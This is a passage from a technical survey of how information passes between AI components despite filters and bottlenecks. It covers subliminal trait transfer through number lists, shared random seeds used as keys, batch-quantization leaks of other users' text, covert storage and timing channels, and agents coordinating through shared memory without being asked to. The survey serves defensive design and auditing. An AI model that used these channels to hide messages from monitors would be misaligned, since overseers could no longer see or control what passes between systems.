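The divergence D is never negative, and it is zero when s is the teacher's prompt, so no other prompt predicts the data better. Under mild conditions on the model, no other prompt does equally well, so enough data will completely identify the teacher's prompt.

Hu and colleagues then recovered prompts from real data that had passed a format filter. Their method first finds a list of vectors that makes the model predict the numbers well when used in place of a system prompt. It then asks the model to put those vectors into words and keeps the sentences that predict the numbers best. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, which covered four animals. Several standard prompt-search methods never named the right animal. In one of them, a language model looked at samples of the data and proposed generic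 instructions about number puzzles. Evidently, the numbers carry enough information to identify the trait, even though a reader would notice no meaning in them.

A stricter filter may only move the signal. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, banned the ways a teacher could express a trait, one at a time, while it was writing. With digits banned, a teacher told to love snails wrote "Snail" where numbers should have been. With the name banned it wrote "snai", and with the first three letters banned it wrote fragments such as "snoo". In another test, they kept the format and banned whichever character the teacher overused most at a given position. A new overused character appeared in 102 of 192 combinations of model, trait and format, and in none of the 24 control runs. When they imposed the same bans on eight teachers, the remaining output still identified the teacher in 45 of 48 cases.

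The bans weakened what students acquired. Under the widest ban, the difference in character frequencies between a raven teacher and a snail teacher remained at 81 per cent of its original size, but the transfer to a student fell to about a quarter. This is consistent with the inequality, which allows an output to carry much less information than the message. A student that looks harmless is therefore poor evidence that its training data is harmless. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher. The students named the cat as their favourite animal 3 per cent of the time when training could change all the weights freely, and 87 per cent of the time when the change in each weight matrix was restricted to a single direction. Hu and colleagues likewise recovered prompts naming the trait from data that had produced no effect in a student.

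The student may also acquire a trait that is not exactly the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong measured how much training raised the probability of 30 possible answers in each of 30 settings. In three quarters of the cases, another answer, often a closely related one, gained more than the teacher's own. A teacher that favoured emerald could make its student favour green. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues found that students could pick up a teacher's topic without its dislike of that topic. Students of a teacher told to hate cats named the cat as an animal they love in 39 per cent of answers, compared with 42 per cent for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8 per cent for the original model. The teacher's attitude made a large difference for the colour crimson, which the student of a loving teacher named as its favourite in 65 per cent of answers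 and the student of a hating teacher in only 3 per cent.

### Whether the two models must share a starting point

Most researchers have held that subliminal learning through numbers requires teacher and student to start from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that, under suitable conditions, training a student on the teacher's outputs moves it in the teacher's direction if both started from the same weights. They also found no transfer between different base models. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) state the requirement outright in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, and Amjith and colleagues repeat it.

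Good evidence supports this view. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated questions. Students built from the teacher's base model improved at counting letters from 27.3 per cent to as much as 59.8 per cent. A student built from a different model reached 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for a control, although it could learn the task when trained on it directly.

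Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher. They generated lists of uniformly random numbers, unrelated to any animal, and estimated how training on each number would affect a small Llama model's preference for elephants. They then left out of the training loss the 27 per cent of numbers estimated to reduce that preference most. The model went from naming the elephant as its favourite animal 17 per cent of the time to 80 per cent, while leaving out numbers at random had almost no effect. All the information was in the choice of which numbers to leave out, which can carry up to about 0.84 bits per number. The numbers that worked best varied between models, even those trained with the same recipe but a different random seed or data order, so a number's meaning in this code depends on the model's particular weights.

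*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) tested the requirement by varying one shared property at a time. It used small models from the Pythia and OLMo families, which come in versions that differ in their random initial weights, the order of their training text, or the text itself. Each teacher learned to prefer an animal and then generated lists of numbers. A student trained on the filtered lists, and a matched control student trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows how often a student gave its teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did and, for those runs, the median increase over the matched control.

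| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise among those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: identical models | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: identical models | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same initial weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
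| OLMo: different initial weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The results show that transfer does not require shared initial weights. When both initial weights and data order differed, 5,010 Pythia runs beat every control, and chance would rarely have produced more than 586. But sharing makes the effect much larger. Among the runs that beat every control, the median rise was 0.8 points, and the other four fifths of runs are left out of that figure, so a typical run showed even less. A few pairs showed much larger rises, up to 61.1 points. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so it may overstate what happens in ordinary use.

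These findings conflict with the earlier failures less than they seem to. The letter-counting test of Dubiński and colleagues has 3,300 questions, which gives a sampling error of about half a point for each student, so an effect of 0.8 points would be hard to see. Tang and colleagues could detect an effect that small only because they ran thousands of students. Feng and colleagues also report weak transfer between base models.

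In the OLMo rows, models with the same training text and different initial weights did somewhat better than models with the same initial weights and different text. This suggests that initial weights are not always the most important thing to share. Part of the code may therefore come from what models learn about numbers from similar text, and many models would have this part in common.

Transfer also depends on which model is the teacher. Tang and colleagues paired versions of Pythia saved at different points in its training and found that the abilities to pass on and to acquire a preference develop separately. Some versions passed on a preference more strongly to later versions than to copies of themselves. A developer who sees no effect in a student trained from the teacher's own base model therefore cannot conclude that the data are safe for other models.

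### Competing explanations

Researchers disagree about which feature of the numbers carries the trait. An early proposal was that certain tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of a particular number. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes later work which found that the trait still transfers without the entangled tokens. The later work traced the signal to a few positions in the lists where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens.

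Tang and colleagues found that much of the signal can lie in how often each number comes first in the teacher's replies. When they built new lists by drawing numbers independently at those rates, the lists kept 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. Earlier experiments on larger models had found that shuffling the teacher's numbers across replies removed most of the effect, which suggests that the signal there depended more on the numbers' order or context. An observer who counts the frequencies would still need the model to learn that an excess of some number stands for a bear.

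Blank and colleagues argue that the teacher's system prompt acts mainly like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations, and that training gives the student a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote its lists left students with almost none of the trait, and undoing the corresponding change in a trained student removed more than half of the effect. As the theory predicts, the traits for four animals whose vectors could not steer the base model also failed to transfer to students. The theory also explains why transfer between models is weak, since a vector that means "owl" in one model will not generally mean it in another.

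Hadley and Gultepe trace the effect to accidental structure in the weights. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The noise made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, whereas it should have weakened the transfer if the link between owls and numbers came from meaningful associations. This fits the idea of a private code, because the noise gives the teacher and student extra arbitrary connections that no other model has. It does not show that shared initial weights are required, as Hadley and Gultepe conclude, since accidental structure may be only one source of the code. They also disagree with Blank and colleagues about students of prompted teachers, which in their experiments did not behave as if they had acquired a steering vector.

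Even if the steering-vector theory is right about simple preferences, it does not seem to cover everything that can transfer. Dubiński and colleagues taught a model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a skill no model could have had beforehand. The predictions of its student, which was trained on unrelated text, explained 38 per cent of the variation in those outputs, against 92 per cent for the teacher's. The best single steering vector did as well as the student on inputs like those in its training, but on inputs halfway between them it explained only 11 per cent of the variation, compared with the student's 29 per cent.

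That experiment worked only with a wider channel, in which the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible tokens at each position. When the student learned from the chosen tokens alone, it explained nothing. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues had a teacher answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for 90,000 number lists answered in French on 23.5 per cent of such prompts. A student trained only on the numbers reached at most 17.0 per cent, and needed 4.5 million lists to do so.

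This matters for any system that logs its messages and later trains on them. In the shopping agent of Jacob and colleagues, a single review score carries at most 3.5 bits, but a log of a million scores can carry up to 3.5 million. If a developer fine-tunes the privileged model on that log, the size bound on its later behaviour is that of the whole log, even when the next message it reads is blank.

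## Shared randomness

Two components can hold copies of the same random bits, for example because they started from the same seed. If nobody used X to choose those bits, they reveal nothing about X by themselves. But one component can use them to encode a message that only a holder of the same bits can decode.

In the three-bit example, let K be a fair coin toss that both the encoder and the decoder know. The encoder sends the top bit of X unchanged when K is 0 and flipped when K is 1. Whatever X is, the message is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so I(X;B) = 0. A decoder that knows K undoes the flip and recovers the top bit. Its best guess at X is right 1 time in 4, as if the encoder had never flipped the bit, while someone who sees only the message is still right 1 time in 8. Cryptographers call this scheme the one-time pad, and Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that it hides a message perfectly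 from anyone without the key.

The measured bound fails completely here, since it gives a limit of 0 bits and the decoder gets everything the channel has room for. The size bound survives. With K as the side input, the bound derived earlier for a component that reads more than B becomes

I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;K) + I(X;B|K) = I(X;B|K) ≤ H(B) ≤ log₂|B|.

The term I(X;K) is zero because K is independent of X. Winter (2002), in *Compression of sources of probability distributions and density operators*, uses the same argument to show that a sender must use at least as many bits as the receiver's output reveals about the source, no matter how much common randomness they share.

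An auditor who measures zero information about X in a message has not limited what the decoder can learn about X until they rule out shared seeds or repeat the measurement with the seed held fixed. A limit on the message's length bounds what the decoder can learn without either step, as long as the seed is independent of X.

In principle, a short key can hide only a short message. When K is independent of X, the measured figure is too low by I(X;K|B), which cannot exceed H(K). Suppose the encoder uses one coin toss to mask the top bits of two independent sources. Each message alone appears to carry no information, but the two messages match exactly when the two top bits match, so measuring them together finds 1 of the 2 bits. In practice, this limit is little help to an auditor, because a pseudorandom generator can stretch a 64-bit seed into a million-bit stream. A million-bit secret masked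 with that stream still leaks at least 999,936 bits to someone with unlimited computing power, but if the generator is cryptographically strong, any test the auditor can feasibly run will find nothing.

### What shared randomness can achieve

Information theorists have worked out how far shared randomness can replace communication. In the usual problem, an encoder sees a long sequence of source values, and a distant decoder must produce a sequence of outputs as if a particular noisy channel connected the two. *Distributed Channel Synthesis* (Cuff, 2012) gives the exact number of bits this takes.

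Let the source values be independent draws from one distribution, each with finitely many possible values. The encoder sends R bits per source value, and the two sides share R₀ random bits per source value that are independent of the source. A pair (R, R₀) is achievable if, as the sequence gets longer, the joint distribution of inputs and outputs becomes statistically indistinguishable from that of the noisy channel. Cuff's theorem says that, apart from boundary cases, a pair is achievable exactly when there is a variable U such that X → U → Y is a Markov chain, X and Y have the joint distribution that the channel would give them, and

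R ≥ I(X;U) and R + R₀ ≥ I(X,Y;U).

One can think of U as a description of the desired output. The message has to supply whatever information U contains about the source, but shared random bits can supply the rest.

For example, suppose the source is a series of fair coin tosses, and the output should show each toss with probability 1/4 and a blank otherwise. The output reveals 0.25 bits per toss. Without shared randomness, the encoder must send 0.81 bits per toss, because the message must also carry some of the randomness that determines where the blanks fall. If both sides share 0.81 random bits per toss, the encoder needs to send only 0.25 bits per toss. Both sides use the shared bits to choose where the blanks fall, and the encoder sends only the tosses that will appear.

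The message can't be shorter than I(X;Y), since the data processing inequality gives R ≥ I(X;U) ≥ I(X;Y). Shared randomness can't lower this bound, but it can remove a margin that a designer was counting on. A designer who caps the channel at 0.5 bits per toss, believing that this behaviour needs 0.81, will be wrong if the components share a seed.

The theorem allows a vanishingly small error. *Exact Common Information and Exact Channel Synthesis for Correlated Gaussian Sources* (2026) describes a proof by Yu and Tan that, for one kind of binary source, perfect imitation takes strictly more communication. An adversary rarely needs perfect imitation, so it is safer to plan with the lower communication requirement. Kurri and colleagues explain that common randomness reduces communication when the whole output sequence has to look like the channel's, but not when only the long-run frequencies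 have to match. A component that only needs to act on X correctly on average therefore gains no capacity from a shared seed, though it does gain concealment.

Components without a common seed may be able to create one. In the coordinator example described earlier, each processor ends up knowing both random bits, so one transmitted bit creates two bits of common randomness. Courtade (2013), in *Outer Bounds for Multiterminal Source Coding via a Strong Data Processing Inequality*, gives a general limit, correcting an earlier theorem by Zhao. Suppose that two components see long sequences of correlated observations, V and W, and that the first sends the second R bits per observation. Let C(R) be the largest number of random bits per observation that they can then agree on. The limit is

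C(R)/R ≤ 1/(1 − s*),

where s* is the largest possible value of D(Q_W‖P_W)/D(Q_V‖P_V). Here P_V and P_W are the actual distributions of the observations, Q_V is any other distribution of V, and Q_W is the distribution of W that would result from it.

If V and W are independent, s* is 0 and the components share only the bits they send. If V is a fair coin and W copies it with one error in ten, s* is 0.64, so each transmitted bit can yield up to 2.8 shared bits. With one error in a hundred, the limit rises to 25. Removing common seeds from the configuration files may therefore not be enough to prevent shared randomness if both components can observe, say, the same network delays. The size bound still applies, provided the delays are independent of X and the designer counts the bits the components use to agree on a key.

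### Batch normalization in contrastive learning

In a well-known case from contrastive learning, a way to train image encoders without labels, trained networks exploited something like a shared key. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan et al., 2019) describes a method called MoCo, which makes two random views of each image by cropping it and changing its colours. One encoder turns the first view into a list of 128 numbers, called the query, and another turns the second view into a similar list, called the key. Training rewards the encoders when the query is closer to its own key than to as many as 65,536 keys from other images. The encoders send each other no messages, and the designers intended the content of the image to be the only link between the two lists, so that the encoders would have to learn to recognize it.

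Batch normalization created a second link. It rescales the values inside a network by subtracting their average over a group of images and dividing by their standard deviation, so the output for each image depends slightly on the others in its group. He and colleagues processed 256 images at a time on eight graphics processors, each of which normalized its own 32. A query and its key would then be in groups made from the same 32 images, and the similar averages could leave a recognizable signature on both. The competing keys came from earlier groups with other signatures, so the encoders could match a query to its key by signature, without recognizing the image.

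Kaiming He and colleagues reported that the model appeared to "cheat" in this way. Its accuracy on the matching task quickly rose above 99.9 per cent, while a simple classifier that used the encoder's outputs to name the objects in images soon got worse.

They shuffled the images before distributing them among the processors for the key encoder, then restored the order afterwards. The query encoder kept the original order. Each output still depended on its group, but a query and its key were now grouped with different images, so their signatures no longer matched. This stopped the model from using the signatures as a shortcut and let them keep batch normalization. With shuffling, a linear classifier trained on the encoder's outputs reached 60.6 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, better than other unsupervised methods with encoders of similar size.

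Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, measured how much a similar leak hurt an object detector. The detector's last stage examines many regions of an image, and each processor normalized regions that all came from a single image. The detector scored 30.7 on average precision, a measure of detection quality that runs from 0 to 100. Shuffling the regions among processors raised the score to 41.7, and so did computing the averages across all processors. Without any normalization in that stage, the detector scored 41.1, about 10 points higher than with the leak.

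The damage appears at test time because batch normalization normally switches to fixed averages from the training data, which removes the signature. Wu and Johnson demonstrate this with an image classifier trained on groups that always held two images from each of 16 classes. The classifier did well when test images were grouped the same way, but badly when they were grouped at random or when it used fixed averages.

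Later methods dealt with the problem in several ways. SimCLR and BYOL compute the averages across all processors. In SimCLR, the competing examples come from the current batch, so every candidate carries the same signature, which therefore cannot identify the match. Other methods use running averages in the encoder that the training signal does not update. One contrastive method had already switched to layer normalization, which removes the link altogether by rescaling each example using only its own values.

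### Shared randomness in current systems

Sampling seeds are the most obvious source of shared randomness in language models. A model normally samples each token from its calculated probabilities, and the seed determines the outcome. The model has no access to the seed, but two copies with the same seed and prompt will tend to produce the same tokens. If a designer prompts each copy to generate a random number in private, both may generate the same number, which can then serve as a key that neither had to send. The designer can prevent this by giving each copy a separate seed.

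Training can also be a source of shared randomness. Dropout switches off a random set of a network's units at each training step, and two networks with the same design and seed may lose the same units each time. Two networks may also see their training data in the same order. Any lasting effect of these choices is in the weights, where it can contribute to a private code. Sharing the data order alone may not matter much, since it did not make subliminal learning more frequent in the Pythia experiments of Tang and colleagues.

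Batch composition is harder to control. Servers process requests from many users together, and *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of fairness audits, points out that an auditor of a hosted model usually cannot control or observe who else is using it. Fixing the seed does not help because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the seed controls the sampling but not the numerical calculations behind the probabilities.

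Those calculations depend on the batch because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The server's software chooses the order partly by the size of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters answered a prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable token. It produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". With software that always adds in the same order, all 1,000 responses were identical.

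Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batching changes a model's most probable next token. They ran a small Qwen2.5 model on the same text alone and in a batch of 32. With 16-bit float16 numbers, the most probable token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19 per cent), always where the top two tokens had almost equal scores. It never changed when they repeated the run alone. In a comparison of number formats on another processor, float16 produced 45 changes, the coarser bfloat16 produced 320, and 32-bit numbers produced none.

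At the float16 rate, a text of 1,000 tokens would contain at least one change about 85 per cent of the time if changes were independent. Someone able to rerun the model could then often tell which of the two batch sizes had produced the text. Two components whose requests run in the same batch therefore share a little randomness. The shared variable may take only a few values, because batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64 had identical effects in these tests. The size bound still holds when the server's load is independent of X.

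An auditor who tests only one text length or batch size can wrongly conclude that a model's output never depends on its batch. In bfloat16, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no effect of batch size on texts of 512 tokens. On texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 altered the gap between the top two scores at more than half of the steps, but a batch of 32 never altered it.

Software can remove the dependence, but it slows the server. In tests by Thinking Machines Lab, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with an improved version of this software. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for reproducible output could cut a server's total throughput by 56 per cent, because every other request in the batch had to use the slower software too.

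In these examples, a request's output depends on the size of the batch but not on what other users wrote. *Quantamination* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) shows that some settings also expose what other users wrote. To save memory and time, a server can round a network's internal values to 256 levels. If it uses one scale for the whole batch, the spacing between levels is the difference between the largest and smallest values in the batch, divided by 255. An extreme value in one user's request then changes how the values in everyone else's requests are rounded.

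Foerster and colleagues ran an attacker's request and a victim's request in a batch of two. The attacker saw only the probability of the top token in their own output, and tried different candidates for the victim's token until one reproduced that probability almost exactly. On three small models, with up to 135 million parameters, this recovered 99.6 to 100 per cent of the victim's tokens. Those figures exclude runs that took more than four hours, which included most runs on text unlike the model's training data. Larger batches and numerical noise would make the attack harder on a commercial server.

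The attacker and the victim have no channel between them, so the measured bound and the size bound are both 0 bits, and both fail. The rounding scale is a side input that depends on the victim's text, so I(X;K) is no longer zero and the proof of the size bound does not apply. Computing a separate scale for each token removes the leak. Many language-model servers did this by default when Foerster and colleagues surveyed them, but the standard 8-bit floating-point mode of vLLM, a widely used server program, used one scale for the whole batch.

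## State kept in the environment

Two components can communicate without sending a message if one changes something the other later reads, such as a file, a database entry, a tool's settings or the time a reply takes. This adds a second path to the causal diagram, X → E → Y, where E is the state of the environment. Text that stays in a model's prompt creates a similar path, but the upstream component writes that text and can choose what to reveal.

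In the three-bit example, suppose the channel carries only the first bit. The upstream component also creates a temporary file if the second bit is 1, and waits an extra second before replying if the third bit is 1. A downstream component that can list the files and read a clock can recover all of X, although the channel log contains only one bit.

The damage depends on how much the upstream component can write. If the downstream component receives a k-bit message and reads, once, a store that can hold m bits, then

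I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;B,E) ≤ H(B) + H(E) ≤ k + m.

A file that either exists or doesn't adds 1 bit to the bound. A file of 1,000 bytes can add as many as 8,000 bits, not counting its name and modification time. Anything in the store that the upstream component cannot alter adds nothing, as long as it is independent of X.

This bound covers a single reading. If the upstream component rewrites the store between readings, r readings can carry up to rm bits in total, so even a one-bit store can eventually transmit a message of any length. Similarly, n uses of the channel can carry at most nk bits, so in the three-bit example three uses, one per digit, can reveal all of X. Wiping the downstream component's memory after each message does not prevent this if someone else keeps its three outputs.

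### What agents pass through stores

Language-model agents will use such a path even if nobody tells them it exists. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents an arithmetic task each and a store for intermediate results, which the instructions described as part of the agent's own workspace. Two of the tasks were halves of one computation. In one run, one agent received the number 659838 and another received 861298. Each had to add the digits of its own number, which gave 39 and 34 respectively, and report the product of the two sums, 1,326.

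The agents had no way to send messages, so a bound calculated from their messages would be 0 bits. A six-digit number has at most 54 possible digit sums, so each agent needed up to 5.8 bits about the other's number. With a shared store, both agents answered correctly in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 in a second version of the experiment that another researcher built independently. With private stores that looked the same to the agents as the shared one, the score was 0 of 50 in both versions.

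The agents used the store far more when an ordinary instruction told them to check the workspace again before submitting. With that instruction, agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read one another's entries in all 50 runs. Without it they did so in 1 of 50, because they looked at the store only once, before their partners had written anything. The store's capacity was the same in both cases. Seeing no traffic through a store therefore gives a designer little assurance that a change of prompt won't start it. Shared caches can also serve as such a store. Abrahamsson and colleagues note that agents in separate OpenAI test environments turned one into a message board in July 2026.

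Counting reads can also overstate the effect on the output. In the run described above, two agents with unrelated tasks saved their results under the same name, and one result overwrote the other. The agent that lost its result read 77, noticed the error and submitted its own answer of 52.

A large project can have many of these paths. *Transect* (2026), which describes a way to reconstruct long agent runs from their logs, found 922 records of access to shared files across 131 agent sessions in one run, 346 of which linked one sub-agent to another. These figures count accesses, and a single access can transfer an entire draft.

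Stores also carry information between separate sessions of the same agent. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) presents a benchmark of tasks that depend on this. For example, a customer might agree on a refund in one session but tell the agent not to issue it yet. In a later session, the agent needs the amount but is not told it. Agents never succeeded at such tasks without a memory, but with one they succeeded 55 to 100 per cent of the time on the easiest tasks, depending on the type of memory and the subject.

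In early runs, some agents issued the refund immediately. The later session then counted as a success because the database already showed the refund, even if the agent had remembered nothing. Mishra and Mishra now count a success only if the required change happens during the session itself. This corrects the score, but information can still pass between sessions through the database, where an agent in a later session can find the refund.

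The agents also often failed to use the information they retrieved. On the hardest tasks, one type of memory retrieved the correct value in 55 sessions, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

### A budget for repeated answers

*DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) addresses the repeated use of a memory. In its example, a meal-planning app can question a user's personal assistant but cannot read the assistant's memory. No single answer mentions diabetes, but a long series of suggestions that all take account of blood sugar reveals the diagnosis.

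The system never shows the memory to the model that writes the answers. A trusted interface reads the memory and picks an instruction from a fixed public list, such as "give advice suitable for someone watching their blood sugar." It picks partly at random, and each pick causes some privacy loss. The interface adds that loss to a running total for every protected attribute that the memories it read could reveal, so a question about cheap dinners may add to the totals for both diabetes and debt. When a pick would push an attribute's total over its cap, the interface gives a generic instruction instead.

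With a cap of c, changing the memories related to one attribute changes the probability of any transcript by a factor of at most eᶜ. If c is 1, a whole conversation can move even odds between two versions of these memories to at most 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73 per cent. Unlike nk, this limit does not grow with the number of questions. It still depends on the Markov condition that the answering model receives nothing from the memory except the chosen instructions. It also does not fully protect an attribute if the designer overlooks a memory that could reveal it.

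### Feedback and directed information

When the upstream component can read the downstream component's outputs, information can flow both ways, and ordinary mutual information does not distinguish the directions. Suppose message B₁ is followed by output Y₁, and then message B₂ by output Y₂, where B₁ and Y₁ are independent fair coin tosses, B₂ repeats Y₁, and Y₂ is blank. The messages and outputs share 1 bit of mutual information, but that bit passed upstream from Y₁ to B₂, and the messages had no effect on the outputs.

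James Massey introduced directed information in 1990 to separate the two flows. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, use a longer version of this example to explain it. Writing Bⁿ for the messages B₁ to Bₙ, and likewise for Yⁿ, the definition is

I(Bⁿ → Yⁿ) = Σ I(Bⁱ; Yᵢ | Yⁱ⁻¹),

where the sum runs over the steps i from 1 to n. Each term counts what the messages so far tell about the current output, beyond what the earlier outputs tell. In the two-step case,

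I(B² → Y²) = I(B₁;Y₁) + I(B₁,B₂;Y₂|Y₁) = 0 + 0 = 0 bits.

Comparing each message with the outputs before it gives the upstream flow, I(Y₁;B₂|B₁) = 1 bit. By Massey's conservation law, the two flows always add up to the ordinary mutual information, so directed information can never exceed it.

Feedback can make the measured bound too low as well as making the ordinary figure too high, so even a cautious designer can't ignore it. Suppose B₁ is blank and Y₁ is a coin toss by the downstream component. The upstream component reads Y₁ and uses it as a one-time pad key to encrypt the top bit of X, which it sends as B₂. As with a shared seed, I(X;B²) is 0, but the downstream component can recover the top bit, which it outputs as Y₂. Unlike in that case, the components share no seed, and the downstream component reads only the messages. The directed information from messages to outputs is 1 bit, which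 is correct.

The correct bound holds for any X that is settled before the exchange begins, provided each output depends on X only through the messages so far and the earlier outputs:

I(X;Yⁿ) ≤ I(Bⁿ → Yⁿ) ≤ I(Bⁿ;Yⁿ) ≤ nk.

The proof of the first step uses the chain rule to split I(X;Yⁿ) into terms of the form I(X;Yᵢ|Yⁱ⁻¹). Adding the messages Bⁱ alongside X cannot make a term smaller, and once Bⁱ is included, X contributes nothing further, so the terms sum to the directed information. The size bound therefore still holds with feedback. A designer who would rather measure than rely on the bound has to estimate directed information, which is difficult for long sessions because each term involves the whole history. Tsur and colleagues report that conditioning on a variable S changes directed information by at most H(S), so ignoring a one-byte setting can make the estimate wrong by at most 8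 bits.

### Confinement and noninterference

Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run someone else's program on confidential data without the program leaking the data to the program's owner. The program might store the data until its owner next calls it, write them to a file, or encode them in the bill for its services. Restricting the bill's format can limit that last leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but Lampson thought that eliminating it would take much more drastic measures.

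Programs can also communicate more subtly through file locks. On some systems, a program cannot open a file for writing while another program has it open for reading, so a program can signal a 1 by holding a file open and a 0 by closing it. Two more files keep the sender and receiver synchronized, so three locks are enough to transmit data of any length. A program can also vary how heavily it loads the computer, which its owner can detect by watching other programs slow down. This signal is noisy, but a suitable code will get the data through as long as the effect isn't zero.

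Confinement requires that the program keep nothing from one call to the next, and that any program it calls be either trusted or confined. The customer must also control what the program puts into the bill and into covert channels, which are effects, such as system load, that were not meant for communication. The operating system has to enforce this, for instance by slowing the program down. A less demanding option, for customers who can accept some leakage, is to limit the capacity of the covert channels, which relies on a size bound. Either way, someone has to list the channels, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

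Lecture notes from Purdue University summarize a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who concluded that a system can close its storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency. Closing the covert channels, however, seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty.

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, replaced the list of channels with a condition on the whole system, called noninterference. Take any sequence w of commands from all users, and let w′ be the same sequence with the commands of group G deleted. Group G does not interfere with user u if

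output to u after w = output to u after w′, for every w.

In the opening example, deleting the command that creates the temporary file changes what the downstream component finds when it looks for the file, so the system fails the test.

A bottleneck needs a weaker condition, because the upstream component is supposed to have some influence. Goguen and Meseguer also define a version of noninterference that deletes only certain commands. If deleting everything the upstream component does except sending messages never changes the downstream component's view, then that view depends only on the messages and the downstream component's own commands. The timing of a message relative to those commands can still carry information, so it counts as part of B.

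Noninterference doesn't use probabilities or measure how much information leaks. A system that leaks one bit in a rare case fails, just like one that copies out its whole database. Satisfying the condition gives a stronger guarantee than a measurement of leakage would, but only for the outputs in the model. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their output function includes all the information the system gives its users, and they leave out whatever users learn by other means. If the model has no clock, a system can satisfy the condition and still leak information through how long it takes to reply.

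### Encrypted traffic

Encrypted network traffic shows how much can leak when the message itself is well protected. An observer who cannot read the packets can still see their size, direction and timing, and may be able to tell which website someone is visiting. If X is the website, the chain rule divides the leak into three parts, as Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage*, explain:

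I(X; size, direction, timing) = I(X; size) + I(X; direction | size) + I(X; timing | size, direction).

The total does not depend on the order of the features, but each feature's share does.

They applied this to visits to 95 websites over Tor, an anonymity network. Tor sends data in cells of 512 bytes, so size reveals almost nothing. They used three simple statistics for direction and timing, each sorted into five ranges. They also tested two defences. FRONT adds dummy packets, 41 per cent more packets in this dataset, and TrafficSliver splits the traffic over several routes so that the observer sees only one.

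| Information about the website (bits) | No defence | FRONT | TrafficSliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of packets that are incoming | 0.637 | 0.236 | 0.095 |
| Added by the average gap between packets | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.042 |
| Added by how often the direction reverses | 0.219 | 0.200 | 0.167 |
| Total | 0.874 | 0.457 | 0.304 |

FRONT removed 63 per cent of the information in the share of incoming packets but had little effect on the information in the reversals. The timing figures are too small to interpret. Estimates made by counting cases tend to be too high, and with 95 websites and 19,000 visits per dataset, the error in this term could reach about 0.07 bits even if timing carried no information. An estimate of this kind is almost always above zero, which weakens the point Liu and colleagues make that their confidence interval for the FRONT figure excludes zero.

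The totals are also not upper limits on what an observer can learn, because the full record of packets can carry more information than three statistics computed from it. Sorting the share of incoming packets into 20 ranges instead of five raises the leakage measured from that share, with no defense, from 0.637 to 1.139 bits. An earlier paper by the same team, *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (Liu, Cheng and Liu, 2026), cites a 2018 study of 100 websites on Tor in which many features combined revealed about 6.6 of the 6.64 bits needed to identify the site.

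The earlier paper also proves a lower bound on the leak:

I(X;Y) ≥ (1/(2 ln 2)) · (ρ(Δ − 2LC)/2)².

Here Δ is the average difference between two applications in some statistic of their traffic, and C is how much the system distorts the traffic before anyone observes it. L is how sensitive the statistic is to that distortion, and ρ is the share of the remaining difference that the observer can see. The bound applies only when 2LC is smaller than Δ. A defence can avoid the bound by distorting traffic enough, for example by sending equal-sized packets at a constant rate, but one such scheme more than doubles the bandwidth. The leak is therefore inevitable only for systems that must stay efficient, much as Lipner concluded about covert channels.

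Designers of AI agents face the same trade-off over reply times. If a downstream component can distinguish 16 delays, timing can add as many as 4 bits to each reply, more than the 3.5 bits in a review score from the shopping agent of Jacob and colleagues. Releasing every reply after the same delay would remove those bits, but every reply would then take as long as the slowest.

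## What the inequality leaves open when its premises hold

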